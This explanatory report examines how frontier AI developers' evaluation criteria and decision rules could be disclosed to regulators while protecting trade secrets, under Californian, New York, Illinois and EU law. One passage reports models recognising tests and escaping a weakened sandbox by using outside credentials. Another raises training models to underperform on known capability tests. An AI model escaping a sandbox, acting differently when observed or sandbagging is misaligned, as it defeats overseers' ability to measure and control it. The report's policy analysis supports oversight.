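# Disclosing Frontier AI Developers' Evaluation Criteria to Regulators While Protecting Trade Secrets

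## What evaluation criteria are and why developers keep them secret

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into protected computer networks, and whether it could speed up AI research. Each company then decides what the results mean under its own safety framework, a document that sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

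Lawmakers have begun to build on these documents, but developers mostly publish a verdict on a model with some supporting results. To check the verdict, a regulator needs the evaluation criteria, meaning everything that turns a test of a model into a verdict: the tasks, the grading, the test conditions, the threshold and the decision rule. Developers publish some of these and withhold others, partly because they regard them as trade secrets. Outside AI, lenders, carmakers, trading firms and pesticide manufacturers have long faced versions of the question of whether officials can examine withheld information without destroying its secrecy.

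### From a test to a verdict

An evaluation starts from a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain capability thresholds, and most of these are described in words rather than numbers. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, beyond the tools they had in 2021. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. xAI and Magic, a smaller company that builds coding models, rely more on benchmark scores.

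Nobody can test for OpenAI's threshold directly, because that would mean giving novices a model and seeing whether they produce a weapon. The developer instead chooses substitute tasks, such as exam questions on laboratory protocols or a planning exercise with a harmless organism. Multiple-choice questions can be graded with an answer key, but a long research plan needs expert graders and a scoring scheme, and strict and lenient graders can place the same plan on different sides of a cutoff.

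The test conditions matter as much as the tasks. They include how many attempts the model gets, how long it may work, which tools it can use, whether engineers have switched off its refusals, and how hard they have tried to draw out its best performance (elicitation). Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

The decision rule defines which results count as reaching the threshold. It may be a single number, a condition across several tests, or a loose instruction to consider the evidence as a whole. Someone at the company then judges the results, weighing any that conflict, and approves a verdict.

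The conditions and the rule can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at solving 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 20% chance of solving each task per attempt, with independent attempts. With one attempt per task, it solves 20% of the tasks on average. If it gets five attempts and a task counts as solved when any of them succeeds, the chance of failing a task is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the model solves about 67% of the tasks on average.

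| Hypothetical rule | Share of tasks solved | Verdict at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% | Not reached |
| Three attempts, any success counts | 49% | Not reached |
| Four attempts, any success counts | 59% | Reached |
| Five attempts, any success counts | 67% | Reached |
| Five attempts, at least three must succeed | 6% | Not reached |

The model is the same in every row. A regulator who receives only the words "threshold not reached" cannot tell which row the developer used, and so cannot check the verdict. Adding the single-attempt score of 20% would not be enough, because it doesn't show whether more attempts would help. If the model always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, the score stays at 20% however many attempts the rule allows. The regulator would also need the result of each attempt and some estimate of how many tries a real attacker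 would get.

### What one developer publishes

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's most recent one covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released on 9 November 2026. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the card that month in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, with long quotations.

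For biology and chemistry, the open question was whether Mythos 5.2 had reached a threshold that Anthropic calls CB-2. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, CB-1 concerns making known weapons and CB-2 concerns making novel ones. Anthropic published many details of the tests behind its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.2. Participants used the model to work on one of two scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic said the model persistently showed poor judgement,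 such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

A reader therefore has the threshold in words, the outline of the tasks, some of the grading and a time limit, but not the decision rule. thezvi agreed with the verdict but could not tell what higher number, such as 4 out of 10 on feasibility or 30 working days, would have changed it. He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, though he grants that most of the resulting decisions are good. The Opus 5.5 card comes closer to a rule. In it, Anthropic reasoned that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in a previous model. To apply that rule, an outsider would have to know how much improvement removes a disqualification.

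Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress, but that number alone doesn't settle whether a model has reached it. thezvi reports a point estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits at 2 or more. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. The judgement holds if the test is whether the point estimate is below 2, but not if the developer must be able to exclude a doubling, which is the ground on which thezvi argued for the opposite verdict.

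The threshold's wording adds a further complication, because it applies where Anthropic will "observe or expect" the acceleration. A day after the release, Anthropic stated in an update to the registration document for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Little new evidence can have arrived in a day. The answer changed because the company had moved from what it observed in one model to what it expected of its research as a whole.

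Some of the tests behind such verdicts are private. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of how staff used the model, which had problems with sample size and framing. In an updated version of the review, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal suites of research tasks, and that METR had seen some of this evidence through other collaborations with the company. Anthropic also changes its thresholds. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both automated AI research and novel weapons, so two "not reached" verdicts issued a few months apart may be based on different thresholds.

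### When a criterion is a trade secret

In the European Union, Directive 2016/943 defines a trade secret by three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret. In the United States, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 uses much the same definition. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

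Under either definition, a company can show information to others and still keep it a trade secret. Companies routinely show secrets to employees, suppliers and prospective buyers under confidentiality agreements that bar them from passing the information on. The same applies to an inspector, meaning an official or appointed outside expert who may see confidential material under a duty of secrecy. Competitors learn nothing from the inspection, so the information keeps its value, and disclosing it only on binding terms is itself a reasonable step to keep it secret. The Directive also leaves in place any law that requires a company to disclose secrets to the authorities.

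Publication is another matter. Once anyone in the trade can read the criterion it is no longer secret, and no court can make it so again. (In the United States, a government that publishes a company's secret may owe compensation for a taking, an appropriation of private property.)

After an inspection, a trade secret's protection depends on the inspectors keeping it confidential. If one of them leaks it, the developer may have a claim against that person, but the secret is still lost if the material spreads far enough. This is a reason to give few people access. Under the Directive, judges in a trade-secrets lawsuit can restrict access to documents to a limited number of people, which English lawyers call a confidentiality ring.

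The definition of a trade secret fits some parts of an evaluation better than others. A private set of tasks that took experts months to write has obvious value to a competitor, and so does a technique for getting a model to perform at its best. The commercial value of a decision rule is harder to see, because a rival gains little from learning that a developer allows five attempts and sets the threshold at 50%, unless the rule also reveals something else, such as what an unreleased model can do. A developer that redacts a decision rule from its published framework under the redaction clauses in the laws of California, New York and Illinois would therefore need a substantial argument for calling the rule a trade secret. Avoiding embarrassment over a lenient rule is probably not the kind of commercial value the definition requires.

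### Gaming and dangerous content

Developers also have reasons for secrecy that don't depend on competition. One is that people can game a test they know. Public test questions often end up in training data, so a model may do well because it was trained on them. When the test is for dangerous capabilities, a developer in a hurry to release might instead be tempted to train the model to do badly on the known tasks while leaving the underlying ability largely intact.

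Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company had also run more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Better behaviour presumably explains some of that fall, but the percentages alone cannot show how much of it comes from the model recognising a test. This problem is likely to get worse the more a model's training data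 contain about the tests.

The risk of gaming is a weak reason to withhold criteria from a regulator. The developer already knows its own tests, so hiding them from officials doesn't stop the developer from tuning to them. The risk is a reason to keep tasks off the internet, and perhaps to give the regulator some tasks that the developer has never seen. It hardly applies to thresholds and decision rules, because the developer wrote them.

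The remaining reason for secrecy is that some test content is dangerous in itself. For example, if a question tests whether a model can fix a failed step in growing a pathogen, its answer key explains how to fix it. A developer would be right not to publish such material even if it had waived all its trade secrets.

### Who might see what

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, has tried to sort this material by audience. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) covers only biology and focuses more on hazard than on commercial interests.

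| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Anyone | The research question, methods in outline, an example question without hazardous details, headline findings and general risk level, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Full threat models (the detailed routes from a capability to a harm), in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results, techniques for enhancing the model |
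| Private disclosure | The developer and, when appropriate, relevant government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private datasets |

An item's tier can depend on the test result. For instance, the name of the tested model is normally public, but not if the test has exposed a serious weakness that anyone could exploit.

Government agencies appear in both restricted tiers, so the scheme could let a regulator see nearly everything. However, an ordinary civilian regulator may not get access to private datasets, which would include many test questions, because the brief lists their recipients as developers, evaluators and "national security stakeholders". The brief also has no entry for decision rules. The public would see the general risk level and an outline of the test, but not most of the reasoning that connects them, because the detailed interpretation of what results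 mean for risk goes to trusted networks.

The experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation techniques. Many thought they should, but the Forum's brief suggests that developers might instead publish something more abstract, such as the hours they spent on elicitation. Some experts also argued that developers should be more open about all parts of an evaluation when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, because developers can release a model with fewer safeguards on the basis of such a claim, so it most needs checking. An account of how a model failed to help with a weapon also usually reveals less than an account of how it succeeded.

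### How far published documents take an outsider

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' management of AI risk, has tested how much an outsider can learn from the frameworks alone. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each company received a score on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, with supporting quotations and reasoning. A company that wrote "we may consider" got less credit than one that wrote "we will". One researcher first scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

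Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would have scored 51%, which means much of the shortfall is in things at least one competitor already does.

Thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation, where a company that copied the best practices of all twelve would still score only 28%, the lowest ceiling of the four groups. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds. Many wrote of "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. OpenAI did better by setting its threshold for AI self-improvement at a generation's worth of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, the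 prompts that get a model to drop its refusals. OpenAI scored 90% for justifying its elicitation methods, while five companies scored zero.

Stelling and colleagues also found decision rules that no reader could apply in advance. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that they scored, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. The required safeguards therefore depend on what a competitor does and how Anthropic interprets it.

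The low totals need careful interpretation. The benchmark is explicitly aspirational, and a young industry was bound to compare poorly with nuclear power. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Other raters also consider research output and system cards, and they rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave it 21%. These caveats do little to weaken the narrower finding about thresholds, because anyone can check the frameworks for the numbers.

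The more serious limit for a regulator is that Stelling and colleagues could score whether a framework contains a threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model or whether the company sticks to it. They give one case where the public record allowed a little more. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Outsiders could notice this only because xAI had published the draft. Stelling and colleagues concluded that to judge whether a company's process is any good, an assessor would need its internal documentation and data on whether its safeguards work as intended.

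## California, New York and Illinois: published frameworks with redactions

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. California's law is in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties under Illinois's begin on 1 January 2028. All three let developers redact parts of what they publish. None gives state officials a right to demand the full text, although an outside auditor in Illinois will be able to read it from 2028.

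### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a safety framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including the security of unreleased models, the use of outside evaluators, and "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version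 and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Each new model also needs a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. No clause requires developers to disclose the tasks, the grading or the decision rule. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

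Some material goes only to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, as are reports of critical safety incidents and reports from whistleblowers. The summaries cover only one kind of risk, and the developer can write them without stating any decision rules.

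A developer may redact the published documents only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but no clause specifies who may ask to see it. The exemption from public-records requests doesn't mention unredacted frameworks, presumably because the legislature did not expect the state to hold any.

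A court could still rule on a redaction. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant" document. A framework with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant, and the obvious evidence would be the unredacted text the developer retained. But the Attorney General would have to suspect that a redaction was unnecessary before seeing the text under it. The office may have general powers to subpoena company records, but SB 53 doesn't add any.

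The suspicion could come from an employee who chooses to report. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General with reasonable cause. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, adds that older state law protects every California-based employee who reports a breach of SB 53 to a government agency.

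California had considered stricter requirements. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required audits and let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of a developer's records. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped the audit requirement to address opponents' concerns, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the requirement to publish assessments of internal use.

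### Voluntary verifiers in California

California returned to outside checks in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up what Senator Jerry McNerney's office called a "voluntary flexible framework" under the state's Government Operations Agency, starting on 1 January 2027. In this framework, independent verification organisations that meet expertise requirements will assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

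An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analysed, would have created a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards.

The two laws don't guarantee that a regulator can see a developer's decision rule, because participation is voluntary and a developer that doesn't want to show its rule to a verifier can decline to take part. The registry may make it easier to find a competent auditor, but being listed doesn't give an auditor access to a developer's files. The laws could matter more later, because a legislature that wanted to make audits compulsory would already have a supply of qualified people.

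### New York's copy of the Californian clause

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required large developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version dropped this requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

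The replacement text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, closely follows California's law. It has the same grounds for redaction, the same duty to describe and justify each redaction, and the same five-year retention period. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services receives the confidential summaries about internal use. Penalties are higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

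One difference that could help a regulator is that the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter, while SB 53 uses only the word "describes". Kodama and Chen read this as requiring more detailed frameworks.

The new office's power to make rules may also let it obtain unredacted frameworks. The Act lets the office consider further reporting requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". Developers may redact the documents they publish, but sending a framework to the office is not publishing it, so the office could plausibly demand a complete copy. A developer would reply that the Act never mentions unredacted copies and that legislators had just removed a clause that did. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments, but not frameworks, from public-records requests, so the office would have to protect a complete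 copy under the general exemptions in New York's records law.

### Illinois sends in an auditor

Illinois has the only one of the three laws that gives an outsider access to the unredacted text. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315 and which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, repeats California's requirements on frameworks and redactions almost word for word. From 1 January 2028, it also requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this annual audit as the significant step beyond California and New York.

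The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. For security, the developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises, forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require confidentiality. This is close to the kind of inspection that preserves trade secret protection.

The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks. That section contains the redaction clause, so an auditor who finds an unnecessary redaction should report it as a deviation. The section also requires the developer to follow its own framework. It does not require the auditor to assess whether the thresholds are low enough or the tests hard enough, so a developer that faithfully follows a lax decision rule would pass.

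Officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If either office asks for the report, it again gets a redacted version. The developer therefore redacts the report on its own conduct before the state reads it, limited only by the same permitted grounds. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two offices from freedom-of-information requests, even though the Act creates no duty to hand one over. Its members must have thought an official might obtain one another way, perhaps in a lawsuit.

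| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the framework duty | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the public sees | Redacted framework and model reports | The same, with the framework "in detail" | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report |
| What the responsible agency sees beyond that | Summaries of internal-use risk | The same, and perhaps frameworks if the office makes a rule | Summaries of internal-use risk |
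| Express right of the Attorney General to unredacted text | None | None | None |
| Auditor with unredacted text | None required | None required | Yes, every year |
| Who can overrule a redaction | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues; the auditor can only object |

### Who would see the number of attempts

Suppose a developer's framework states that a model reaches the hacking threshold if it solves half of a set of tasks within five attempts at each. Before publishing, the developer blacks out "five" and notes beside it that the redacted text is a testing parameter and a trade secret. The hypothetical model described earlier misses the threshold with three attempts per task and reaches it with four, so readers can't tell from the published framework whether that model reaches the threshold.

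In California, a developer keeps a redacted number in its files for five years, and perhaps nobody outside the company ever sees it. The Office of Emergency Services receives only the developer's summaries. The Attorney General would learn the number if an employee disclosed it or if a lawsuit over the redaction reached discovery.

In New York, the position will be the same on 1 January. It will change only if the new office makes a rule requiring developers to submit their frameworks, and a developer then fails to persuade the office or a court that a redacted copy is enough. The words "in detail" don't settle that question, because developers have the right to redact the details too.

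In Illinois, the first auditor would see the number of attempts in 2028, possibly at the developer's offices and without being allowed to write it down. The auditor could check that the testers had given the model five attempts, and could object that this number is not a trade secret. The developer would probably redact the number again in the report that the Attorney General receives. But if the objection were left unredacted, it would give the Attorney General grounds to sue that California's Attorney General would lack.

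A cautious developer can avoid having to justify a redaction or keep an unredacted version by never writing the number into its framework. The laws prescribe topics, and a sentence such as "we allow a realistic number of attempts" covers the topic. The developer also has a legal incentive to be vague. As Kodama and Chen stress, the commitments in a framework are binding under SB 53, so a company that commits to five attempts and then tests with three risks a fine. xAI's removal of specific capability thresholds between the draft and final versions of its framework, described above, shows how easily a developer can drop a number without redacting it.

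New York's requirement for detail discourages such vagueness. The Illinois audit may discourage it more effectively, because the auditor has a right to necessary materials beyond the published documents. For example, if the five-attempt limit appears only in an internal testing manual, the auditor can ask for the manual.

### The developers' case for redaction

Anthropic supported SB 53 and had set out its own preferred rules two months before the bill passed its final committee hearing. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), it proposed that the law require developers to publish their frameworks "subject to reasonable redaction protections for sensitive information". It wanted any such law to stay flexible, because evaluation methods go out of date within months and rigid government standards would therefore do harm. Developers would certify their own compliance, and lying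 about it would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply.

For system cards, however, Anthropic suggested redactions for information that could compromise public safety or the safety and security of the model, and did not mention trade secrets. All three states gave developers more protection than Anthropic had asked for, because they allow trade-secret redactions in reports on individual models as well as in frameworks.

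Other companies' representatives wanted less regulation altogether. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned that some groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented redaction as a way to protect intellectual property. Illinois legislators amended SB 315 after Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency raised concerns, and the changes included protocols for protecting proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

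The case for allowing redactions has some force. Publication would give a useful testing method to every competitor, including those in countries where no American court could stop them from using it. A right to redact may also lead to more complete frameworks, since a developer that can black out a sensitive passage has less reason to omit it. And if every state collected unredacted copies, a breach at the least secure agency would be enough to expose the secrets.

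These are mostly arguments against publishing frameworks or storing them in government offices, and they give little reason to stop one official from reading a framework. The Illinois security measures would work just as well if the reader were a state employee. If the official reads the framework on the developer's premises and takes no copy, there is nothing in a government system for a hacker to steal or a journalist to request.

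### Hattingh's two remedies

Most of the problem was visible before any of the three laws was final. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, examined draft bills from New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. He accepted that AI companies have valuable secrets that the law should protect, but objected that the bills settled every conflict between secrecy and safety in favour of secrecy.

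He thought even a valid redaction could make a framework useless. For example, if a developer invents an efficient testing procedure that a rival could copy from its basic premise alone, the developer may black out the whole procedure and still comply. He also thought doubtful redactions could survive because nobody tests them. The definition of a trade secret is broad enough that a company can nearly always make some argument, and usually only a court settles whether the argument is right. Until then, a company that wants to hide something for a worse reason can call it a trade secret.

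His first remedy is a public-interest exception. A developer could not rely on trade secrecy to redact information if disclosing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or the developer's protocols for managing them. Redactions on other grounds, such as public safety, would remain possible. The second remedy is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer submits its redactions to the Attorney General with a justification.
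2. The Attorney General assesses them against the legal standard.
3. If the Attorney General objects, the developer can respond and propose another way to disclose what matters.
4. The developer publishes the revised framework.

Hattingh left open whether review should be mandatory, how heavy the developer's burden of justifying a redaction should be, and whether an independent body should do the review instead. He pointed out that companies already have to defend secrecy claims under several states' fracking rules and under federal rules on hazardous chemicals, which also let members of the public petition to have a claim challenged.

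The enacted laws contain neither remedy, so his central criticism stands. He wrote that every bill except California's let the Attorney General request the unredacted framework, but the final New York and Illinois laws lack that right, which leaves them worse on this point. The limits on redaction are slightly better than he feared. He described the drafts as letting developers redact whatever they considered necessary, but the final laws allow only redactions that "are necessary", a standard a judge can apply against the developer.

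His doubts about auditors also still partly apply. He thought a private auditor chosen by the developer was unlikely to have the interest or the expertise to judge a disputed trade secret. Illinois reduces the conflict of interest by banning financial ties and result-dependent fees. But the developer still picks the auditor each year, and the Act requires technical knowledge of AI safety, not of trade secret law.

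Hattingh considered the exception the more important remedy, partly because he feared that unqualified protection now would strengthen constitutional challenges to stricter laws later. The procedure is more useful to a regulator trying to check a verdict, because its first step alone would show an official the unredacted criteria, with little burden on the developer. The exception forces publication, which nobody can undo if the decision is mistaken. It also applies only to trade secrets, so a developer might relabel a redaction as cybersecurity. A review procedure would need to cover all the permitted grounds for redaction to catch that.

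The procedure would probably work quickly for the five attempts. The Attorney General would ask how a rival could profit from the number, and the developer would struggle to answer. If it had a good answer, it could offer to publish a range instead. A range of four to eight would let readers work out that the hypothetical model had reached the threshold, but a range of one to ten would not.

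## The European Union: documented criteria and a procedure for disputed secrets

In the European Union, a regulator can demand the number that a developer might redact in California. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most capable models to document their evaluation criteria and give the documents, including any trade secrets, to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises these models. Another regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, covers how the Commission tests models and decides whether anyone else may see what a company claims is secret.

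### The duty to document

The AI Act calls developers "providers" and classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models with systemic risk. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including the testing process and results, and to give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence can be exempt from this duty, unless the model has systemic risk.

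Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. For models with systemic risk, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, the provider must describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including "evaluation criteria, metrics and the methodology on the identification of limitations". The annex doesn't define "evaluation criteria". A developer could read the term narrowly, as the marking scheme for each test, and leave out the rule for reaching a verdict from several results. The text doesn't rule out that reading, though it fits badly with the duty to describe whole strategies, since a strategy presumably includes what the developer does with the results.

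Providers cannot withhold the documentation from the AI Office to protect trade secrets. Article 53 protects trade secrets when a provider informs the companies that build products on its model, so those companies may receive less, but it makes no such exception for the authorities. It places any trade secrets the authorities obtain under the confidentiality rules of Article 78, which would be pointless if providers could withhold them.

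The weakness of the duty is that the documents stay with the developer until someone asks for them.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) send the AI Office much of this material without waiting for a request. The Code is voluntary. Providers may rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence. Those that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

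A signatory's safety framework must set thresholds, called "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must describe capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also explain and justify its decision rule, meaning how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The developer must give the framework final approval at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval.

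The Code also requires a safety margin for uncertainties such as weak elicitation, which could change the verdict on the hypothetical model described earlier. With three attempts per task, the model scores 49% and falls below a threshold of 50%, but a developer would struggle to defend one percentage point as a safety margin. Anthropic would have the same difficulty with its estimate of 1.88 if it used its research threshold of 2 as a tier under the Code.

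Before releasing a model, a signatory also writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Together, the framework and the report cover every part of the evaluation criteria.

| Part of the evaluation criteria | What the AI Office receives under the Code |
|---|---|
| Tasks | A description of the tests and tasks |
| Grading | How the developer scored the evaluations, and how the scores compare with human baselines where these apply |
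| Test conditions | How the developer ran the evaluations and elicited the model's abilities, and how scores differ between settings |
| Threshold | The risk tiers in the framework |
| Decision rule | How the developer uses the tiers, why it considers this model's risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold |

The conditions in the last row are similar to those thezvi looked for in Anthropic's system card and could not find. A developer might still describe them in terms too general to be useful.

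The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. Five samples can easily miss grading errors. If graders mis-scored one output in ten, five random samples would include an error only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5), while 30 would include one 96% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and given these figures it usually should.

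Developers may redact the Model Report only where national security laws that bind them require it, not to protect trade secrets. An American developer could therefore leave out test results that its government had classified, but could not withhold its number of attempts as a trade secret.

The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer that the office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim version at once and the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim version gives the developer's reasons for proceeding but not the test documentation, so officials may have to wait up to three weeks before they can check those reasons. Developers don't have to report on models they keep for internal use.

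The public sees far less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code does not provide for a review of these removals before publication, so in that respect the EU is no stricter than California. But AI Office staff can compare the summary with the full text, which Californian officials don't have.

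The Code lets developers decide how high to set each threshold. Risk estimates may be qualitative, so a developer may still try to present a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" as a measurable tier. But the Code requires tiers to be appropriate and developers to justify them, so the AI Office can object to a lax rule even if the developer follows it faithfully, whereas an auditor in Illinois would have to pass that developer.

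### From a written request to a test of the model

If the documents are missing or unconvincing, the Commission can begin with a written request. *Article 91* lets it ask for the documentation or for "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they supply.

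The Commission's power to ask for additional information covers more than descriptions. If a developer has outlined a test in general terms, the Commission can ask for the test questions, the internal manual that sets the number of attempts, or the result of each attempt, as long as it needs them to assess compliance.

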